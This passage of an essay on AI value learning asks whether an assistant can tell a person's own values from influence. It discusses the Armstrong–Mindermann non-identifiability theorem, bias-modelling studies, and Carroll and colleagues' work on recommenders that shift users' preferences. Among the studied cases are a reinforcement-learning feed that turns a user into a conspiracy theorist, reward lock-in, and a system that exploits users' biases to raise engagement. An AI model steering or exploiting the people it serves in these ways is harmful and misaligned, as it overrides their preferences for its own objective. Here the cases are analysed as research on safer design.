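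Betty rejects her passion for the cause when she discovers that it came from wanting to impress Beatrice. But people tend to think less of someone who takes up a cause to impress a friend, so Betty may be rejecting her passion because she wants to be admirable. A desire for approval could therefore explain both her passion and her reason for giving it up.

Byrnes thinks approval also affects which changes in their own desires people welcome, since they are generally happy to change in ways that would impress the people they admire. He illustrates the resulting double standard with the joke "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed". If he is right, a person who reflects on whether her parents educated or manipulated her may be relying on what the people she admires count as manipulation.

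Even so, people can use a standard to criticise those who taught it to them. If the student's parents taught her to be honest, she can object when she finds out that they hid the letters from the engineering school, and she doesn't need an unshaped standard of honesty to do so.

### Reflective equilibrium and convergence

This is why the best defence of idealisation claims only that reflection can correct someone's beliefs, not that it removes the effects of her upbringing. Reflective equilibrium, a term associated with John Rawls, is the stable state that someone would reach by adjusting her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. In Carlsmith's example, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is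 no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three beliefs conflict even if his mother taught him all of them, and he can use two of them to correct the third.

Reflective equilibrium can start from values that have already been shaped. It requires only that a person can revise any part of her outlook in light of the rest, including her rules for reflecting. Carlsmith accepts that people do this. For example, someone who learns that her favoured way of reflecting would make her give up a value she cherishes may decide that this way of reflecting is flawed.

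This answers the complaint that every standard comes from somewhere. But a person may still not revise the parts of her outlook that most need it, because being able to revise a belief gives her no reason to do so. The Deferential Wife could revise her view that her husband's interests matter more than hers, but everything else she believes may support it. The woman who hates washing up and is ashamed of hating it has more reason to revise her attitudes, because they already conflict. So a thorough and consistent upbringing is the hardest kind to correct by reflection alone. Meeting people who live differently might provide that conflict, which is a reason to keep Yudkowsky's condition about growing up together.

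A person can also reach more than one equilibrium, depending on how much she decides a simple principle should count against a strong intuition about a case. In science she can favour whatever balance has led to true theories. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason to use the same balance for values if there is no independent truth for them to match.

Comparing people who were raised differently could show whether idealisation removes the effects of upbringing. Suppose an AI could accurately simulate versions of the student who grew up among doctors, in the fishing town and in a strict religious community, and have each reflect in several different orders. If they all ended up with much the same values, those upbringings would have made little difference to the result, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as a polished version of her family's opinions. Human nature or the common problems of human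 life might explain the agreement, or there might be moral truths that careful people tend to find.

Convergence would not rule out influences that all the versions shared. If every community had taught its children that animal suffering doesn't matter, all the versions might still believe it at the end. The procedure itself could also produce the agreement, as it would if a hypnotist gave every version the same suggestion. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him as he becomes fully informed. To guard against this, we would have to vary the procedure as well as the starting point, and distrust any procedure that could have led people to agree on any view at all.

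Agreement wouldn't fully settle the question of authority either. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject that self, even if every way of idealising him led to it. Someone who believes in moral truths could reply that wide agreement is evidence of what is right, but she would still have to show that idealisation tends to lead people toward the truth.

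Nobody has run such a test. The studies of children's sharing are about ordinary upbringing, so they don't show what the same people would want after long, well-informed reflection.

Partial agreement seems much more likely than complete agreement, and it could still be useful. Carlsmith expects that few if any of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. The student's idealised selves might be divided between medicine, engineering and marine biology but agree that her assistant shouldn't lie to her. Yudkowsky's proposal requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He thinks that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not encourage anyone to fill their lives with them.

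Even an AI that relied only on such vetoes would need a reasonably accurate model of what the student values now. In the hospital ward illustration, the weights were given as 0.4 and 0.6, but a real assistant would have to infer them from what she says and does.

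## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from influence

Suppose the student does have a core of values that nobody gave her, such as a love of music that began before anyone talked to her about medicine. Her assistant can't observe that core, so it has to infer what she wants from what she does and says. Even a complete record of her behaviour wouldn't be enough to separate those values from the influence of others.

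### A reward and a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains someone's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists independently developed much the same method and have used it to predict, for example, how a lower tax on new cars would affect Denmark. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

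The method has to assume something about how well people choose. Drivers mostly know where they are going, so assuming that they choose sensibly does little harm, but the same assumption goes badly wrong for other behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that assumed she plans well might conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines she misses.

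To avoid this, the AI has to infer how she plans as well as what she wants. Call what she wants her reward function, R. Her planner, p, is whatever turns wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. Then

p(R) = π

Behaviour is evidence about π, but the AI has to find both p and R, which is like recovering two numbers from their product. Other people's influence could be in either one. The family's influence on the student is part of R if it has changed what she wants, and part of p if it only makes her act against what she wants.

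### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour puts no limit on what the reward function might be. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. They assume the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would add nothing.

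The ambiguity between what a person wants and the mistakes they make can do a great deal of harm. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half as bad as the worst possible loss. Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward is harmless because the best action stays the same.

A natural reply is that scientists always face many explanations that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Unfortunately, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

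- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always does what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does in each situation, and always does what she wants least.

The proof compares each of these with her policy. Let K stand for complexity. A short program can turn any correct explanation into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the absurd explanations. So for small constants c₁ and c₂,

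K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(π) + c₂

and therefore

K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

This holds for every explanation that fits her behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the absurd ones. We can also construct a fourth rival by reversing all the rewards in the sensible explanation and having the planner pursue the opposite of its reward. This produces the same behaviour and is almost equally complex. An AI that relied on simplicity to choose between explanations couldn't tell what she wants from what she most wants to avoid.

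The constants are small only if the programming language can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. They argue for this but don't prove it. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the sensible explanation can at best be about as simple as the absurd ones.

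People nevertheless guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. We assume, for example, that a man who trips on the stairs didn't want to fall. But these assumptions differ somewhat between cultures. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

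### Three readings of the student

We can easily rule out the idea that the student hates everything she does. An invented case in which she chooses medicine whenever her family is watching and music whenever she is alone is harder, because a sensible friend could believe any of the three explanations.

| Reading | What has value to her | How she plans | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Music (10) and her family's approval when they see her choose medicine (20) | Well | Medicine, if her family will see it |
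| B | Only music (10) | She conforms when watched | Music, away from her family |
| C | Only medicine (10) | She lapses when alone | Medicine, with people who keep her at it |

Her behaviour is the same on all three readings. On reading A, she compares 20 for medicine with 10 for music when her family is watching, so she chooses medicine. When she is alone, she compares 0 with 10, so she chooses music. On reading B, she does what she wants only when she is alone, and on reading C, only when she is watched.

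Now suppose the assistant can help her get into a university near home, where her family will be watching, or one far away. Going far away leaves her 10 worse off on reading A, because she gives up approval worth 20 for music worth 10. It leaves her 10 better off on reading B and 10 worse off on reading C. So the same move would free her if B is right and ruin her plans if C is right. On both A and C she should stay near home, but if her family stops caring about medicine, she should switch to music on A and find someone else to keep her working on C.

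The assistant could experiment, for example by offering her a place in a famous orchestra, worth 30, while her family watches. If she turns it down, the version of reading A in the table is wrong, but a version in which approval is worth 40 still fits. If she accepts, reading B still fits with a small change, which is that she conforms unless the stakes are high. The theorem guarantees that some such change is always possible, although enough changes may make a reading hard to believe.

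Real data would often be less informative than this, because it might not record who was in the room. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, warns that when a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. If the student were watched half the time and the assistant didn't know when, it might conclude that she likes medicine and music equally and chooses between them at random.

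### Assuming which mistakes people make

One approach is to tell the AI in advance which mistakes to expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue what is close in time. In its model, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31.

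They applied the model to someone walking to lunch in a small simulated town. Over three trips, she ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which she reached by a long detour that avoided the shop. A model without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

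The normative assumption here is that her preference from a distance is her real one and the pull of the nearby doughnuts is a mistake. Someone who thinks people show what they truly want in the moment could accept the same equations and draw the opposite conclusion. Evans and colleagues tested their model against people's judgments, so the agreement they found may show only that those people share the model's assumption. They list finding another standard as a priority.

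Before the assistant sees anything the student does, its designers would have to decide whether conformity belongs on the list of mistakes. If they include it, the assistant can arrive at reading B. If they leave it out, the assistant will probably treat her family's approval as one of her values.

An incomplete list can also make a mistake look like a value. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that a sensible-looking reward function may fit people's behaviour even if the model wrongly assumes that they notice everything. A driver who doesn't see a patch of ice might then seem to enjoy driving over it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a model that is wrong about how someone decides still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. So the assistant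 may get no warning that its answer is wrong.

### Learning the mistakes from other choices

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. To rule out the absurd explanations, they also assumed either that the AI already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. The AI watched 8,000 demonstrations and inferred the rewards, and they measured how much of the maximum reward it could obtain using those inferences. On average across the simulated people, it obtained about 67% if it assumed they were perfectly rational and 80% if it assumed they were rational but noisy. It obtained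 about 90% when it used tasks with known rewards to learn how they planned, and roughly 85% when it started by assuming they were close to optimal. Without that starting assumption it obtained almost nothing, as we would expect from the theorem.

The learned planner was a neural network that only approximated good planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. For perfectly rational demonstrators, an exact planner obtained 98% and the learned ones about 87%. Better networks might fix that, but the method would still need the assumptions.

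Assuming that the student is close to optimal favours reading A, because she makes no mistakes on that reading, whereas on readings B and C she makes a mistake in one of her two situations. Reading A counts her family's influence as part of what she values. An AI that assumes people are close to optimal will therefore tend to infer values where there may only be pressure.

Tasks with known rewards could support reading B. If the assistant knew that she prefers vanilla ice cream, and saw her order chocolate whenever her family did, it could infer that she conforms and apply this to her career. But it would need a way to know that she prefers vanilla. If it relies on what she orders when she is alone, it has already assumed that her private choices reveal what she wants, which is what readings B and C disagree about. She may also conform about ice cream but not about her career, since people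 can have different biases in different areas.

### Asking her, or looking inside

Another option is to ask people how they want their own preferences treated. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning, and suggest that some of these assumptions could be meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. One person might want her moral values to outrank her tastes, and another might want the AI to disregard her unconscious prejudices and fears. A similar proposal in Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from small comparisons people make between imagined outcomes, and uses meta-preferences to help combine them.

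If the student says she wants a career for the work and not for the praise, that favours reading B over reading A, but only if we also assume that what she says about her motives counts for more than what she does. This assumption is often reasonable, but the theorem applies to speech too, because speaking is behaviour. She may be saying what her friends would admire. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of questions.

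Brain data is more promising because the theorem covers only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win his money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. These goals are opposite, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

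Interpreting brain activity also requires knowing what the signals stand for and which of them count as wanting. A scan might show that the student's reward system responds strongly to her family's approval. Someone who accepts reading A would take this to show that she values approval, while someone who accepts reading B would take it to show how the pressure works.

An AI that learns someone's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos and is designed to get users to watch them to the end. A version with information about both what users liked and which tricks worked on them got them to finish about 77% of its videos. A version that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish about 46%. Users were worse off with the first version than if they had done something else with their time, but better off with the second. Gorman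 and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from them. However, their simulation separated preferences from tricks from the start, and we lack that separation for real people.

### What recent work has changed

Research since 2025 has clarified what an AI can learn under particular assumptions, but it hasn't overturned the theorem. Rawat and Rust still list the fact that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour as a basic difficulty in both economics and machine learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this ambiguity from what someone wants to what she believes about the world. Much of the earlier work, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumed that a person's policy stays fixed while the AI watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption,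 which matters for an 18-year-old who is still finding out what she likes.

The most relevant new result concerns people who misperceive their own experiences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. A biased person sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option succeeds with probability μ, it seems to her to succeed with probability

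ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose 30% of the student's days on a ward are good, and she remembers every good day correctly but half the bad days as good. She then remembers 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% of her days as good, and will behave exactly like an unbiased student whose days really are good 65% of the time. An AI that observes only their choices can't tell the two students apart, however many it observes. In simulations, statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

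People with confirmation bias discount bad news more the surer they already are. An AI can detect this bias better by intervening to make an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to distinguish the two very reliably. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. They leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

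This is progress, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because in it a policy already covers what the person would do under any intervention. The interventions work because Biechy and colleagues assume a particular model of how people learn and allow only two types of person. If the student kept choosing medicine after 16 dreadful days on the ward, she might be discounting the bad days, or she might know how bad they were and want her family's approval anyway.

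*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that, under strong assumptions, an AI can identify someone's exact preferences even if she decides imperfectly. But the result covers only single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where her preferences amount to how bad she thinks one kind of error is compared with the other.

### Hidden values and missing values

The student may still have values of her own, despite the theorem. The poker player either wants to win or wants to lose, even though we can't tell which from her call.

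Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, does make the stronger claim that "human values" are useful descriptions of people and not real objects inside them. A mountain with several summits can count as one mountain or three, depending on how closely we look, and he thinks the same is true of a person's values. He also denies that people always have a preference before someone asks. A person choosing between tea and coffee may make up a preference on the spot, as research on constructed preferences suggests.

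Turchin argues, in part, that situations often predict behaviour better than declared values do. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, 63% of seminary students with time to spare helped a man slumped in a doorway, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. This is good evidence against using people's declared values to predict what they will do. It is weaker evidence that they have no values, since students who cared about both helping and being on time could have behaved the same way.

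If the student's values exist but are hidden, brain data and better theories of how people decide could help the assistant find them. If Turchin is right, the assistant could know every fact about her brain and still have to choose between descriptions of her. His view is most plausible for fine distinctions, such as whether medicine is worth 10 or 12 to her, and much less plausible for her wish not to be injured, which any sensible description of her would include.

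The same ambiguity affects an AI's own influence. If a manipulative advertisement leads the student to buy something, a learner could conclude either that she now wants it or that the advertisement overrode what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their way of describing such cases has no natural zero or default. One obvious default is what she would have done if the AI had left her alone. We could compare her behaviour with that even if Turchin were right about values.

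## Preferences as they would have developed without the AI

Another candidate for a baseline is how the student's preferences would develop if she never installed her assistant. Her aunt would go on talking about surgery, a friend would drop out of medical school, she would spend a summer in a laboratory, and her wish to be a doctor would grow stronger or fade. This baseline removes only the influence of one AI system, so evidence that her ambition came from her aunt doesn't count against it.

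This baseline also changes as she grows up, unlike a record of what she wanted the day before she installed the assistant. By the time she is 25, the two could differ greatly, even if the assistant has had no effect on her.

### A random feed as a stand-in for no AI

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, usually to keep her engaged. A system that plans ahead can gain by moving its users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for those tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted designers to predict such changes before releasing a system. They named a few "safe shifts", preference changes they somewhat trusted, and treated a large departure from these as a warning, without trying to define a bad change.

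Carroll and colleagues discuss two proposals for deciding which preference shifts are safe. The simplest counts any departure from a user's initial preferences against the recommender system. They call this very crude, since people often change their tastes without anything having gone wrong. The other proposal treats "natural preference shifts" as safe. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who knew about all the available content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they substituted the shifts that occur under a recommender that picks items at random.

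A recommender that selects items at random doesn't steer its users towards anything in particular, but it still influences them. Suppose medical schools have paid for 600 of the 1,000 careers videos on a site. A student with a random feed would see medicine 60% of the time, which would not happen if she had no feed. Random selection removes the bias in how the recommender chooses videos, but not the influence of whoever filled the catalogue.

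To measure how far a system has taken someone from a safe course, Carroll and colleagues compare how much she enjoys the items she chooses with how much she would have enjoyed the same items on the safe course:

D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ]

Here xₜ is the item she chooses at time t, uₜ describes her tastes at that time, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes the tastes she would have had on the safe course. Multiplying uₜ by xₜ gives her engagement. D is large if, after a year of recommendations, the student loves videos about bridges that would otherwise have bored her.

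### What the simulation found

The researchers simulated all the users in the experiment because they needed to check their estimates against users' true preferences, which nobody can look up for real people. They described each user's taste as an angle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users tended to pick the items they would enjoy most. Their tastes then drifted toward whatever they expected the feed to offer, though their existing tastes limited the drift. The researchers also made users more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees. Since predictable users are easier to engage, a recommender could increase engagement by moving users toward those angles.

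A myopic recommender was designed to maximise engagement at each step. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. A third, penalised recommender also used reinforcement learning, but its training gave equal weight to the user's actual engagement, the engagement she would have felt with her initial preferences, and the engagement she would have felt after a random feed. The table shows the average totals for 1,000 simulated runs.

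| Engagement according to | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning policy's summed score was 35% worse than the myopic policy's, which was 40% worse than the penalised policy's. Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but it concentrated users' tastes in one small region. If users had kept their original tastes, they would have got nothing out of what they were now choosing. With a random feed, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

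The 40% gap is not very informative, because the penalised system trained on the same three quantities that make up the score. The 35% gap is more informative, because neither system in that comparison trained on the two extra quantities. But the researchers chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company that sells advertising.

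A designer with real users wouldn't know how those users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict this from simulated histories of ten choices each. They used its predictions both to train recommenders and to score them. The penalised system's true score was 15.52, and the network's estimate was 15.15. The unpenalised system's true score was 3.36, and the network's estimate was 7.17. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but made the unpenalised, manipulative one look about twice as good as it was, and overrating a manipulative system is more dangerous than underrating it. The method also depends on an assumption about how people choose given what they want, so it doesn't avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

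### A definition of influence

In the 2024 paper that describes Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues formally defined the idea of a natural course. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward function that never changes.

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process extends the standard Markov decision process with a set of possible "cognitive states" for the person. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state, written θ, has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

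The same action can therefore have several scores. If a policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which of her evaluations should count.

Carroll and colleagues then assume an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the cognitive states that the person would pass through under that policy. An AI's policy π influences her if it leads to a different distribution:

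P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

where H is the number of steps, or the horizon. A goal gives the AI an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best for achieving the goal influences her.

This definition is broad. It includes accidental changes, so an assistant that gave random advice would influence the student if the advice happened to change what she wanted. It also covers both good and bad changes, so a chemistry lesson counts as influence just as flattery does.

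The definition is also too narrow, because it compares only probabilities. Suppose that without the assistant, 60 of 100 students would become doctors and 40 would become engineers. The assistant leads 20 of the future doctors to become engineers and 20 of the future engineers to become doctors. If nothing in the model distinguishes the students who switched, each student still has a 60% chance of becoming a doctor, so the definition may count none of them as influenced even though the assistant changed 40 careers.

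### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the 2024 paper concerns Bob, who starts in his natural state. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently:

| | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
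| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob, whose preferences developed without the AI's influence, wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob, whose preferences the AI shaped, wants it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

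Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning in effect maximise real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. If the AI does nothing for H steps, natural Bob gives every step a score of 10, for a total of 10H. If it influences him at every step, natural Bob gives the first step −100, and influenced Bob gives each of the other H − 1 steps 100. The total is

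−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Doing nothing scores 10H over H steps. Influence scores more than that when H is greater than about 2.2, which means from three steps onward. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100.

Converting Bob lowers the reward once but raises it at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions in which the person can't change back. If the long-run average reward after influence is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

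A short horizon isn't a reliable remedy. Clickbait attracts users immediately and disillusions them later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could let a system learn to addict people. Even a recommender that seems short-sighted can come to behave like one that plans ahead, if it always picks the video with the best predicted watch time for the whole session and its developers keep retraining it on the results.

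Someone could accept all this and still argue from the scores that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That reasoning is harder to accept in another of the paper's examples, where a woman would rather the AI left her alone both before and after it influences her. Before the influence, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward favours the influence only because she scores everything higher after it, and it is doubtful whether scores from different times can be compared in this way.

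An AI could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it scores influence at 100 per step from then on. If he later returns to his natural state, it will make him a conspiracy theorist again, against his current wishes. Learning his preferences again from time to time may not help, because the influenced Bob will say he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

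### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then reuse all of Bob's numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and "doomscrolling" on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

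Most people will probably judge the trainer more favorably than the conspiracy feed, though some will say that Diana is entitled to stay on her couch when she is tired. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot be right about both if nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong.

Comparison with a baseline has the same limitation. Bob's and Diana's preferences differ in exactly the same way from what they would have been without the AI, so the comparison can show that the AI changed both of them, but not that it should have changed only Diana.

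A natural reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues grant that their result depends partly on an incomplete description of each case, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. I think the reply is correct about Bob, but accepting it means no longer using the baseline to tell good influence from bad, because whether a theory is false doesn't depend on what Bob would have believed without the AI.

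### Making the natural course the goal

An AI could also pursue the natural-shifts objective, which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. Unlike an objective based on initial preferences, this one allows for preferences that change as a person grows up. It also protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because he would have stayed there without the AI.

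This baseline fails in the case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score every step of it at −10. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so an AI that followed his natural preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable and no longer have those preferences.

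The result also depends on when the natural course begins. Suppose the AI makes a new plan at each step, based on how Bob's preferences would develop if it did nothing from then on. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he has a conspiracy theorist's preferences at the first step, so the AI shows him more conspiracy theories. He is still a conspiracy theorist at the next step, so the AI makes the same choice again, and this continues indefinitely, even though a single step of inaction would return him to his natural state. A baseline that restarts from the present therefore counts the AI's past influence as part of the person's natural preferences.

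A stricter objective maximises real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of the paper's examples the best policy that meets the constraint is to do nothing. The student's assistant couldn't mention a subject she had never heard of if hearing about it might change her mind. The constraint would also defeat the purpose of tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change.

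Another option is to choose one privileged reward function and use it throughout, as coherent extrapolated volition does with idealised values. With natural Bob's reward function the AI behaves well, and with influenced Bob's it behaves badly, so everything depends on a choice that the model doesn't make. Even a sensible choice can lead to trouble. If we privilege Derek's ambition, the AI again pushes him into a life he hates. (The paper's most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction.)

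### Where she started and where she was heading

Research on the side effects of AI systems involves a similar choice of baseline. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. Designers could penalise it for changing the room, but they would have to choose whether to compare the room with how it was at the start or with how it would be by now if the robot had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues (2022) note that choosing a safe shift corresponds to choosing one of these baselines.

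If the baseline is the starting state, the student's assistant is penalized for any change in what she wants, whoever causes it. Suppose a wonderful music teacher is slowly drawing her away from medicine. The assistant could reduce its penalty by discouraging her from going to lessons, so a rule against manipulation would give it a reason to manipulate her. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because she would have met the teacher without the assistant.

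But the inaction baseline can create a bad incentive of its own. Suppose the student asks the assistant to help her overcome a fear of blood, and it succeeds. Without its help she would still be afraid, so it could now reduce its penalty by making her afraid of blood again. We could exempt changes she asks for, but then we would be relying on her consent as well as the baseline.

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues weighted both baselines equally, which they describe as hedging their bets. That is reasonable when neither baseline is trustworthy alone, though a mixture can also have the faults of both.

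### What counts as doing nothing

An inaction policy is also hard to define in practice, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper. They defend it as a useful assumption for theory, and add that designers should be more careful about influence where it is especially hard to define. In their clickbait example, a recommender has to show its users something, so they treat showing ordinary news as inaction. They chose ordinary news because they expect that a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

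Inaction is no easier to define for the student's assistant. If she asks whether she is good enough for medical school and it stays silent, she may take the silence as a no. Inaction could instead mean that she deleted the assistant last week, that she never installed it, or that nobody has an AI assistant. Her preferences might develop differently in each case.

The design of a product can influence people even when the AI inside it does nothing. Kanwal and Tran separate an AI's actions from the "interaction structure" around them, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. If an app's home screen lists ten top careers, a student may choose from the list without consulting the app's AI assistant.

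Other AI systems complicate the comparison further. If the student hadn't installed this assistant, she would probably have installed a rival. Suppose either one would have steered her toward engineering. She would then have become an engineer without her assistant, so by this baseline it had no influence on her career. The same would have been true of the rival if she had installed that instead, even though AI led her to engineering in both cases. The modest baseline removes one system at a time, so it can miss an influence that many systems share.

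### A budget for influence

Given how much the strict constraint forbids, it may be better to limit influence than to ban it. Kanwal and Tran propose this in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a workshop in January 2026. They regard changes in preference as natural, and are concerned about large or rapid changes that a system causes, especially those that leave people worse off. Their measure of influence at time t is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π and under a reference policy π₀:

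Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The sum of these distances over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and the distance at each step must stay below a limit δ. An assistant with a budget could tell the student about a new subject, as long as it didn't change her preferences too much.

Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but their formulas cap the size of the gap at each moment, so the assistant could open the full permitted gap in one afternoon. To control speed, they would have to limit how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

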